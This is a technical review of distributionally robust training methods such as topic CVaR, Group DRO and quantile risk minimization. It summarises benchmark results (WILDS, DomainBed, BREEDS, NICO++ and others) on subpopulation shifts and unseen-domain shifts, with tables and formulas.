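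Theory suggests that a fixed mixture could do as well. In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) prove that ordinary training on one fixed mixture of the groups solves the Group DRO problem for standard losses such as cross-entropy, provided the model is flexible enough to represent any bounded function. The right mixture is the one on which the best possible model has the highest loss. Subtracting a fixed baseline from each group's loss does not change the structure of the argument, so something similar should hold for topic CVaR. In the idealised case of reviews and news, the right mixture is half and half.

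Finding the right mixture is harder when the groups overlap or differ in difficulty. Thudi and Maddison trained small Transformers on sequences from three artificial random processes and compared the mixtures found by several methods. The average weights that Group DRO used during training were about as good as equal weights. Their own method found better mixtures, and its advantage was largest when the processes were least alike. They point out that Group DRO is meant to produce a trained model rather than a set of weights, so this comparison does not fully evaluate it. On tabular data, with a different kind of model, their optimised mixtures matched the worst-group accuracy of simple balancing in most settings and beat it by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points in three.

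Equal weighting is therefore a plausible but unproven alternative to topic CVaR. The ten LDA topics overlap and vary in size, and equal weights would also give more weight to small topics that the model already handles well. The Yelp experiment shows that an adversary using unlabelled text can find a useful re-weighting, but not that the worst-case objective contributed anything beyond that re-weighting to the result on hotels.

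The choice of test corpus limits the conclusion in a similar way. Oren and colleagues tested only one corpus from outside the training sources, and chose it for its similarity to the restaurant reviews. Anything that makes a model better at reviews should help there. A corpus that resembles neither source, such as fiction or legal text, would be more informative, because there is no obvious reason for extra weight on restaurant reviews to help with contracts. On a newspaper absent from training, topic CVaR might well do worse than maximum likelihood, which did better on the common kinds of news sentence in their comparison.

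### Later tests of topic CVaR

Topic CVaR has had a mixed record as a baseline for newer methods. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) applied it to text classification, again using 10 LDA topics, but replaced the original update with Group DRO's online update. Hashimoto also co-wrote the original paper.

Their first task was to tell positive from negative film reviews. They planted a misleading clue in the training data by putting "so ," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and only 5% of the positive ones. An ordinary classifier learned the clue and failed almost completely on the groups where it pointed to the wrong label. The other two tasks were to detect toxic language in tweets, with groups defined by the label and the writer's apparent dialect. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Only the method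 in the last column used group labels.

| Task | ERM | Topic CVaR | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with planted clue | 2.2 | 5.2 | 67.7 |
| Toxic tweets, 25,000 examples | 53.2 | 45.3 | 74.5 |
| Toxic tweets, 100,000 examples | 19.6 | 16.5 | 55.2 |

On film reviews, topic CVaR's gain over ERM was statistically significant but tiny. On the smaller set of tweets, topic CVaR was 8 points worse than ERM, and on the larger set the difference was well within the variation between runs. When the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose among models, the two methods performed about equally on both sets of tweets.

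The last column shows that DRO could have helped a great deal with the right groups, but LDA did not find them. For the film reviews, Michel and colleagues kept very common words, which topic models normally discard, so that LDA could detect the planted "so". But LDA groups sentences by the words they share, and the groups that mattered here were combinations of a label with a clue or a dialect. In the Yelp experiment, the relevant difference was between restaurant reviews and news, which is the sort of difference LDA finds well.

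These tests all involved subpopulation shift, where the theoretical case for the method is strongest. They cast doubt on whether topic CVaR is robust in general, but they neither confirm nor refute the 2019 hotel result. Nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with longer training, a balanced baseline or a corpus less like Yelp.

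## Worst-group training on unseen hospitals, cameras and molecules

The hotel experiment tested one method on one outside corpus, which Oren and colleagues had chosen for its similarity to restaurant reviews. Koh and colleagues ran a much broader test for their WILDS benchmark. They trained models with Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst training group, on ten datasets from medicine, ecology, chemistry and other fields. One dataset has a pure subpopulation shift. In the other nine, at least part of the shift is to unseen domains, such as a new hospital or a new camera, where Group DRO has no guarantee. Group DRO helped a great deal on the dataset with the pure subpopulation shift but did not help on any of the others.

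### How Group DRO moves its weights

Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each training group and starts with equal weights. At each step it computes the average loss $\ell_g(\theta)$ of each group and raises the weights of the groups with high losses:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta\, \ell_g(\theta))}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta\, \ell_h(\theta))}.$$

It then takes a gradient step on the loss under the new weights:

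$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta).$$

The small number η controls how fast the weights change, and λ is the usual learning rate. Group DRO's weights change gradually and have no cap below 1, unlike topic CVaR's weights, which jump straight to their caps.

Suppose three training hospitals have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and η is 0.01. If the losses stayed constant, the weights after 100 steps would be 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. After 500 steps they would be 0.03, 0.05 and 0.93. In real training, the third hospital's loss should fall as its weight grows, and the weights stop moving once the three losses are equal. But if the third hospital's slides are harder to read, its loss may always stay above the others, in which case that hospital keeps nearly all the weight.

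Koh and colleagues decided when to stop training, and chose other settings, using a validation set with its own distribution shift. For the wildlife photos, for example, the training, validation and test data come from three separate sets of cameras. This procedure selects the version of a model that does best on new cameras, so a poor result for Group DRO can't be explained by model selection on familiar cameras.

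### Results on the ten datasets

The table gives test results, with standard deviations across at least three training runs in parentheses. Higher is better for every metric. Macro F1 averages a score combining precision and recall over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A scaffold is the core structure of a molecule.

| Dataset and task | Test data | Metric | ERM | Group DRO |
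|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Same demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) |
| iWildCam: animals in photos | New cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| RxRx1: genetic changes in cell images | New experimental batches | Average accuracy | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) |
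| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of molecules | New scaffolds | Average precision | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in field photos | New places and times | Average accuracy over domains | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Later years, same regions | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | New countries, urban and rural | Worse of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) |
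| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | New reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Py150: code completion | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) |

On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% that ERM reaches on average over all comments. Much of the gain may come from balancing. Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL and IRM, which encourage a network to treat all domains alike. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features, and IRM penalizes features for which each domain would need a different final classifier. CORAL reached 65.6% and IRM 66.3%, and Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which sampled the minority domain more often. If so, more frequent sampling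 alone accounts for about 10 of the 14 points. The Yelp experiment also left the role of balancing unresolved.

Group DRO scored lower than ERM on all nine datasets with unseen domains. On iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150, the drop is much larger than the variation between runs. The drops on wheat, FMoW and PovertyMap are less certain. On Camelyon17 the drop is far smaller than the variation between runs, and on Amazon it is negligible.

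Some of these drops are weak evidence about whether robustness carries over. For the first five unseen-domain datasets in the table, the metric is an average, and Group DRO trades average performance for worst-group performance, so it could score lower even without a shift. The Amazon result is more informative because the only change is that the reviewers are new, and the metric, accuracy for a reviewer near the bottom of the range, is close to what Group DRO is designed to improve. Group DRO still brought no gain there. It also did no better than ERM on FMoW, which has a worst-case metric too.

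### When two shifts combine

FMoW and PovertyMap combine a subpopulation shift with an unseen-domain shift, and Koh and colleagues found that each shift made the other worse. On FMoW images from after the training years, an ERM model's accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. On images from the training years, its accuracy was about the same across regions.

Group DRO cannot correct such a gap, because it sets its weights using only losses on training data. If the regions have similar losses in the training years, those losses provide no basis for giving Africa more weight.

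When Koh and colleagues included some data from the test years in training, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the later images are not too hard to learn. In PovertyMap, the move to unseen countries widened the gap between urban and rural areas. But on the Amazon reviews, the differences between reviewers were about as large for familiar reviewers as for new ones.

### Why the hardest training group can be a poor guide

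The WILDS results don't show why Group DRO did worse. A likely explanation is that the hardest training hospital doesn't necessarily resemble the new hospital, and giving it more weight leaves less for the others.

Three of Camelyon17's five hospitals supply the training data. If a new hospital resembles the first of the three in the earlier example, Group DRO may have put 93% of its weight on the wrong one. A standard measure of how many groups the weights effectively use is $1/\sum_g q_g^2$, which is 3 for equal weights and about 1.2 for the weights after 500 steps, so the model would learn from little more than one hospital. Piratla notes that training on many domains usually improves robustness because it shortens the distance between a test domain and the nearest training domain. Concentrating the weight on one hospital loses some of that variety.

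A group can also have a high loss for reasons that more training cannot fix. Koh and colleagues point out that densely planted wheat is hard to count reliably, so even a model trained on such fields would still have a high loss on them. Topic CVaR's excess loss would correct for this if someone could estimate the best possible loss for each field, but standard Group DRO uses the raw loss.

Koh and colleagues found a starker case in records of New York police stops, which they considered for the benchmark but left out. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training models only on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparity, so the researchers concluded that the data for those groups was noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Group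 DRO would give those groups more weight without improving the predictions for them.

Very small groups also cause problems for Group DRO. OGB-MolPCBA has 437,929 molecules and 120,084 scaffolds, an average of fewer than four molecules per scaffold. A group that small can easily have a high loss by chance, and Group DRO then gives extra weight to a few unusual molecules, much as sentence-level CVaR did with unusual sentences.

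Piratla's thesis proposes a different rule, Common Gradient Descent, which gives more weight to groups whose training steps also reduce the loss on other groups. A hospital with unreadable slides would get little weight, since training on those slides would not reduce the loss on other hospitals.

A more recent experiment provides indirect evidence that resemblance matters more than difficulty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, fitted a separate classifier for each of 64 camera locations, on top of shared image features. For a new camera, they combined the classifiers, giving more weight to locations whose images had a similar style. Accuracy on new cameras was 61.7%, compared with 44.4% when every location had equal weight. Unlike Group DRO, the method needs unlabelled photos from the new camera. The gain seems to come mostly from common species, because macro F1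 was 11.6, close to ERM's 11.2. On FMoW, where the domains were years, weighting by similarity added only half a point over equal weights.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

A few months before WILDS appeared, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They suspected that many methods for unseen domains looked good mainly because their inventors had compared them with poorly tuned ERM. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with a few domains. In one, PACS, the domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out, and each domain is left out in turn.

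The researchers used the same network for every method, tuned each with a random search over 20 settings, and repeated the whole study three times. When they chose settings on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets and Group DRO 64.8%. More than half of that difference comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where ERM scored 40.9% and Group DRO 33.3%. Group DRO again did worse than ERM on new cameras, scoring 43.2% to ERM's 46.1% on a dataset of camera-trap photos.

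Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. The test domain is assumed to be unavailable, so a researcher who tunes on it reports a result that nobody could obtain in practice. That leaves validating on new examples from the training domains or on an entire domain held out from training. Koh and colleagues report that validating on the training domains gave better results in DomainBed, but in WILDS, validating on held-out domains did as well or better.

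Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement. DomainBed's domains are few and very different, so accuracy on cartoons is weak evidence of accuracy on sketches. WILDS has hundreds of cameras, and accuracy on one set of them is a reasonable guide to accuracy on another. Group DRO did worse than ERM under either selection rule.

### Was the comparison fair to Group DRO?

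Koh and colleagues defend the methods they tested on the grounds that researchers mostly designed them for other settings. This is plainly true of Group DRO, which worked well on CivilComments, the only dataset where its guarantee applies to the whole shift.

But being designed for a different purpose cannot be the whole explanation, because new domains were difficult for every method in the comparison. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for unseen domains, yet it did worse than Group DRO on all four pure unseen-domain datasets where Koh and colleagues ran both. IRM scored 15.1 on iWildCam and 8.2 on RxRx1, compared with 23.9 and 23.0 for Group DRO. CORAL beat ERM on iWildCam, 32.8 to 31.0, but on no other dataset with unseen domains.

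A better defence is that Group DRO protects only the groups someone defines for it, so dividing the data differently could change the result. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses microscope images of proteins in cells, which can be grouped in at least two ways. The training images come from 1,239 plates (batches prepared under the same conditions), while the whole dataset covers only 35 cell lines. Grouping by cell line can hide a badly prepared plate inside a large group, but grouping by plate leaves about 76 images in each group, which makes it harder to identify the worst group reliably.

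The right grouping also depends on the expected shift. If a future plate will differ from past ones mainly in its staining, groups that differ in staining are more useful than groups that differ in cell type. Koh and colleagues grouped the data by domains that suited the applications, such as cameras and hospitals. But a hospital combines a scanner, a staining method and a patient population, so other groupings might have helped more.

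### Aiming at new domains directly

Group DRO treats the training domains as a complete list and prepares for mixtures of them. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat them as a sample. They assume that training and test domains come from a common source, as if someone drew hospitals at random from all hospitals. The aim is then a model that does well on most hospitals the source could produce. If $R_d(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on a random domain $d$, the objective is

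$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_d\left[R_d(\theta) \le t\right] \ge \beta.$$

At β = 0.9, training minimizes the loss level $t$ that the model would stay below on 90% of domains. Raising β towards 1 makes the objective more conservative.

If domains share a common source, the worst training domain can also indicate what to expect from a new one when there are many training domains, but not when there are only three. Suppose $n$ training domains and one new domain are drawn independently from the same source, and a model is chosen without reference to any of them. Each domain is equally likely to have the highest loss, so the new one is the worst with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 1 in 4 for three hospitals and 1 in 244 for the 243 training cameras in iWildCam. The true chance is higher for a trained model, which has already fitted the training domains, but the worst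 of many domains can still be informative.

The method estimates the distribution of losses across domains by fitting a smooth curve to the training domains' losses. For the three hospitals with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a fitted normal curve has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.38. At β = 0.5 the objective is the mean, which amounts to ERM with equal weight on each hospital. At β = 0.9 it is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.95, slightly higher than the worst training hospital's loss.

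The gradient of this objective gives the three hospitals weights of about −0.12, 0.05 and 1.07. Because the first weight is negative, a higher loss at the first hospital would lower the objective by bringing the three losses closer together. No mixture of the training hospitals has a negative weight, so the objective goes outside Group DRO's robustness set. Whether that helps depends on whether new hospitals differ from the training hospitals in the same ways that the training hospitals differ from each other.

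In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports that Group DRO and IRM produce test losses with heavier tails, so the models fail badly on more new domains. Quantile risk minimization should reduce this kind of failure.

Jiang and colleagues recently retested quantile risk minimization against ERM over five training runs and found no such benefit. On FMoW, quantile risk minimization had an overall accuracy of 46.9% and a worst-region accuracy of 28.9%, compared with 46.7% and 30.7% for ERM. On new cameras, quantile risk minimization had an accuracy of 40.8%, compared with 42.3% for ERM. All these differences are within the variation between runs. FMoW was a hard test for a method that needs many domains, because Jiang and colleagues used years as the domains and the dataset covers only 16. The camera test, with 64 training locations, should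 have suited the method better.

### Results with large pretrained models

Most of the WILDS and DomainBed networks were small by current standards, and larger pretrained models have made some of the old benchmarks nearly trivial. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, reached 98.6% on PACS and matched the best published method. The classifier was trained with ordinary ERM on the pooled training domains. Giving it each image's domain raised accuracy by 0.4 points with a small version of CLIP and did not raise it with the large one.

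This does not mean that ERM has learned to handle unseen domains, because CLIP has probably seen many images like those in the test domain. The web contains plenty of cartoons and sketches. For such a model, PACS may be closer to a subpopulation shift than to the unseen-domain shift its designers intended.

Specialised images are a harder test. Gardès and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, a 306-million-parameter vision model, using either ERM or Group DRO. The last column gives the result when they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. They don't report spreads for these figures.

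| Dataset | Metric | ERM fine-tuning | Group DRO fine-tuning | Unchanged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | Macro F1 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 51.4 |
| FMoW, later years | Worst-group accuracy | 40.5 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| Protein images, new plates | Macro F1 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| Chest X-rays, no shift | AUROC | 80.7 | 80.0 | 75.9 |

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it. On iWildCam, Group DRO scored 17 points below ERM even with the stronger network, more than twice the 2021 gap. The two methods tied on the protein images, but in a separate test with cell lines as the groups and only 1% of the labels, Group DRO scored 25.7 and ERM 29.3. This fits the idea that concentrating weight hurts performance most when data is scarce.

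Language models show the older pattern on a smaller scale. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) took a weighted combination of the predictions of eight pretrained language models, and used each training method only to choose the weights. On CivilComments, DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 56.8% to 57.7%. On news headlines, with training on 2012 to 2015 and testing on 2016 to 2018, DRO lowered accuracy in the worst test year from 76.8% to 75.6%. Small differences are unsurprising, because neither method could change the predictions much by adjusting only eight weights.

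FMoW with DINOv3 is the clear exception, since Group DRO gained almost 6 points over ERM. Group DRO could help more here than on new cameras because part of FMoW's shift is between regions that appear in training, and worst-group accuracy depends on balance between them. But the unchanged pretrained network reached 45.0%, only 1.4 points below Group DRO. Most of Group DRO's apparent gain therefore came from avoiding the drop in worst-group accuracy that ERM fine-tuning caused.

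## Groups missing from training, and groups whose contents change

New hospitals and cameras differ from familiar ones in several ways at once, so the WILDS results don't show which difference makes Group DRO fail. Other researchers have created shifts with a single known cause. Some remove a group from the training data and test on it. Others keep every group but change what it contains, for example by training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men who wear them.

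### Learning "bear" without polar bears

Santurkar and colleagues built their BREEDS benchmarks from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They edited this hierarchy by hand, because things with related meanings can look nothing alike (WordNet lists both umbrellas and roofs as coverings). They then chose a level of the hierarchy and used its categories as labels. For each label, they drew the same number of ImageNet classes and split them at random, half for training and half for testing.

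In the Living-17 task, a model classifies animals into 17 kinds, each with two subclasses in training and two different ones at test. For example, the model learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, then has to recognise polar bears and brown bears as bears. The labels and the source of the photographs stay the same, so the missing subclasses are the only intended difference.

The table gives the accuracy of a standard image network, ResNet-50, after ordinary training. For the last column, the researchers kept the network's features and refitted only its final layer, using labelled images of the new subclasses.

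| Task | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses, final layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

People handle this shift much better than networks do. Annotators saw training images from two unnamed categories and had to assign new images to one or the other. On Living-17 and Entity-30, they were as accurate on new subclasses as on familiar ones, within the margin of error. Given the same two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones.

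Santurkar and colleagues then tried several methods that protect networks against corrupted images. With a smaller network, covering random patches of the training images raised accuracy on the new Living-17 subclasses from 58.2% to 59.6%, which is within the margin of error. Adding random noise lowered it to 46.2%, and training on images with altered textures lowered it to 44.0%. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand the most harmful small changes to each image's pixels, sometimes preserved a slightly larger share of the original accuracy. No method improved that share by more than a few percentage points.

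None of these methods re-weights groups, so BREEDS doesn't test Group DRO directly, but the last column of the table helps explain what re-weighting could achieve. Refitting the final layer recovered most of the lost accuracy on Living-17, so the network's features already separated polar bears from wolves fairly well. The original final layer used those features in a way that suited sloth bears and black bears. (The refitted figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the learning rate by test accuracy.) Networks trained from the start on the new subclasses did better still, so the original network also lacked some useful features.

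Re-weighting the training images provides neither the missing features nor the labelled polar bears that made refitting work. Let $L_h$ be the loss on a missing group $h$. A gradient step of size λ with group weights $q_g$ changes that loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_h \approx -\lambda \sum_g q_g\, \nabla L_h \cdot \nabla L_g,$$

where the sum runs over the training groups. Extra weight on black bears therefore helps with polar bears only if the changes that improve predictions for black bears also improve them for polar bears, and do so more than the changes that other groups call for. Group DRO sets the weights by how high each training group's loss is, which says nothing about this overlap.

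### Four shifts in one formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained over 10,000 models in total. They describe each input by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and by an attribute $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of label $y$ as

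$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. The shifts they study affect the other two:

- Under a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with a label in training but not at test.
- Under attribute imbalance, some attributes are much rarer in training than others.
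- Under class imbalance, some labels are much rarer in training than others, which changes $P(y)$.
- Under attribute generalization, some attributes at test never occurred in training with the label in question.

The first three are subpopulation shifts, while the last is a general shift.

The Waterbirds dataset shows how much the middle factor can distort a prediction. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. Since researchers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, a bird's shape and its background are probably unrelated within each label. If so, the best possible model of the training data would classify a bird on land as a waterbird only if its shape were more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. Giving all four groups equal weight lowers this threshold from 62 to 1. If the network's features already record the bird's shape, only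 the way it uses them has to change.

Suppose instead that the test images include birds on snow, and no training image has snow. The middle factor is then zero divided by zero, so it is undefined. If snow occurs in training but only behind landbirds, the factor for waterbirds is zero, and reweighting the existing groups can't change that. A model that ignores the background can still succeed, but group weights don't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

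### What rebalancing repaired

Yang and colleagues split the networks into a feature extractor and a final classifier to locate the problem in each kind of shift. They trained each part either normally or on rebalanced data. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Shift | Rebalanced classifier | Rebalanced features |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
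| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Unseen attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the classifier produced large gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance, as the Waterbirds calculation would suggest. Rebalancing the features helped slightly when some attributes were rare, perhaps because the network had learned too little about them. Neither helped with unseen attributes. Yang and colleagues conclude that features learned by ERM are good enough for some shifts but not others.

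The zeros and small losses are weaker evidence than they look, because the algorithms in the main experiments did not know the attributes and could balance only the classes. Three datasets involve unseen attributes, and in two of them, Living17 and ImageNetBG, every class already has the same number of training images, so there was nothing to rebalance. The same problem affects attribute imbalance, because balancing the classes makes rare attributes more common only if they are concentrated in rare classes.

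### Group DRO on the missing groups

The three datasets differ in what is missing from training. Living17 is the BREEDS task that tests on new animal subclasses. ImageNetBG trains on ordinary photographs and tests on objects placed against random backgrounds. NICO++ has 60 classes and six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed from its training data every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images. Training may therefore include a class and a setting separately but never together.

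The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when attributes are unknown, with standard deviations over three runs in parentheses. Class weighting and class sampling are ordinary training with balanced classes.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Class weighting | Class sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 35.0 (4.1) | 31.1 (0.9) | 25.0 (0.0) | 30.6 (2.3) |
| Living17 | 27.7 (1.1) | 31.1 (1.0) | 27.7 (1.1) | 31.4 (0.6) |
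| ImageNetBG | 76.8 (0.9) | 76.4 (0.2) | 76.8 (0.9) | 77.7 (1.1) |

Group DRO gained 3.4 points on Living17, but a gain of that size can evidently come from the random search for settings, which Yang and colleagues ran separately for each algorithm. Class sampling gained 3.7 points on the same dataset, even though the classes are equal in size and it therefore draws images in the same proportions as ERM. Class weighting, which is identical to ERM when the classes are equal, got exactly ERM's score. Group DRO's gain could still be a case of robustness carrying over to missing groups, since the algorithm treated each class as a group and the score is the accuracy on the worst class. A class that is hard to learn from its training subclasses may also be hard to recognise in its test subclasses.

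Group DRO's deficit of 3.9 points on NICO++ is no more reliable. The test set has 50 images for a typical combination of class and setting, and an accuracy of 35% on 50 images has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Some of the worst groups were probably smaller, because several algorithms scored exactly 33.3%, which is impossible with 50 images. On ImageNetBG the two methods tied. These results give no good evidence that Group DRO helps or harms accuracy on missing groups when it is given only the classes.

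### When the attributes are known

Knowing the attributes makes a large difference when every group has training data. The table compares worst-group accuracy under the two conditions. Yang and colleagues chose settings for the models with known attributes by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so those figures are best cases.

| Dataset | ERM, unknown | Group DRO, unknown | ERM, known | Group DRO, known |
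|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 57.6 | 68.3 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 76.0 |

In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are a rare attribute. Group DRO did worse than ERM when its groups were the classes, but gained 9 points when it was given information about which sentences contained negation. Withholding the attributes therefore explains part of the lack of progress on attribute imbalance in the main experiments.

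Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision across several datasets. On the celebrity faces with known attributes, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision of any class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. The model correctly identified more of the blond men but also labeled more dark-haired people as blond. Its predicted probabilities also became less accurate.

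With unseen attributes, even labelled examples of the combinations missing from training brought almost no gain in worst-group accuracy. NICO++, the only one of the three datasets with attribute labels, allows a more demanding test. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network by ERM and then refits the final layer on group-balanced validation data. On NICO++, that data includes the missing combinations, so DFR had access to labelled examples of them.

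Yang and colleagues applied DFR to 11 pretrained networks with known attributes. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy for all 11. On NICO++, it lowered worst-group accuracy for eight, left it unchanged for two and raised it by 2 points for one. This seems to contradict the BREEDS result, where refitting the final layer helped a lot. The amount of data may explain the difference. For BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues refitted the layer on the full training split of the new subclasses, but NICO++ has at most about 25 validation images per combination, and its final layer must separate 60 classes.

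### Pretraining can supply what re-weighting can't

No algorithm in the main comparison improved on ERM by more than 3 points on NICO++. Changing the pretraining data had a much larger effect. With a vision transformer trained by ERM and unknown attributes, worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after supervised pretraining on ImageNet's standard 1.2 million images. It was 50.0% after pretraining on either the full set of 14 million images or 3.6 billion Instagram photographs labelled by hashtag. On Waterbirds, the accuracies for the three pretraining datasets were 49.4%, 69.9% and 82.7%, respectively.

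The number of images is only part of the explanation, and the kind of supervision and the choice of images probably matter too. A CLIP model pretrained on 2.3 billion captioned web images reached only 30.0% on NICO++ and 45.2% on Waterbirds. The large gains appeared only when the researchers compared supervised pretraining on different datasets.

Still, the direction of the result fits the argument about features. A pretraining set of fourteen million images will include many animals on grass and vehicles in water that the NICO++ training set lacks, so the pretrained network may already have features for a combination that is new to the task. In that case, the group is missing only from the final stage of training, as the cartoons and sketches in PACS probably were for CLIP.

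### The same group with different members

Group DRO assumes that a group's members at test come from the same distribution as its members in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when this is false. They changed only the smallest group in each of three datasets and left the other groups alone:

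- In a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test.
- In the celebrity faces, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses at test.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, and all the methods in it use group labels. LISA blends pairs of training examples to weaken the link between label and attribute. PDE starts from a small balanced dataset and expands it in stages. The last row is the researchers' own method.

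| Method | Digits, original | Digits, changed | Faces, original | Faces, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 42.9 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 | 28.0 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 | 65.3 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Hierarchical set | 73.6 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

On the face dataset, every existing method lost about 30 points or more of worst-group accuracy. This loss again barely showed in Group DRO's average accuracy, which weights the groups by their shares of the training data. The average fell only from 92.6% to 92.4% after the change, because the worst group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of the data.

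The Waterbirds shift was milder. The original dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, Group DRO's score fell from 94.1% on the original test to 91.7% after the change. With the uncorrected labels, it had appeared to rise from 90.6% to 91.7%. The network may represent seabirds and waterfowl more similarly than it does men with and without glasses.

The glasses experiment would become a missing-group problem if the groups were combinations of hair colour, gender and glasses, because the training set has no images of blond men with glasses. Glasses do appear in other groups, so a network may have learned to recognise them without learning that they are irrelevant to hair colour. Group DRO cannot correct for this, because its groups are defined only by hair colour and gender, and the loss on the blond men in the training set may already be low.

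A group's contents can also change just because of which examples were sampled. A training sample with only 56 waterbirds on land would miss a species that makes up 2% of such birds about a third of the time. Jo and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust small groups in particular.

### A ball around each group

Jo and colleagues enlarge Group DRO's robustness set. The adversary may still choose any mixture of the groups, but it may also replace each training group $P_g$ with a nearby distribution $Q_g$:

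$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_g \beta_g Q_g : \beta_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \right\}.$$

The distance $W_\infty$ is the furthest that any part of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every radius $\epsilon_g$ is zero, the set is the same as Group DRO's. A positive radius adds distributions with examples that occur in no training group, and these distributions are not mixtures of the training groups. An f-divergence ball around each group would only reweight the examples already in that group.

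The method needs a meaningful measure of distance between images. Jo and colleagues use the distance between the features that enter the network's final layer, and they forbid any move that changes the label. They set each group's radius to $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so smaller groups get larger radii. In the original face dataset, which has 1,387 blond men and 71,629 people in its largest group, the blond men's radius is about 7 times the largest group's.

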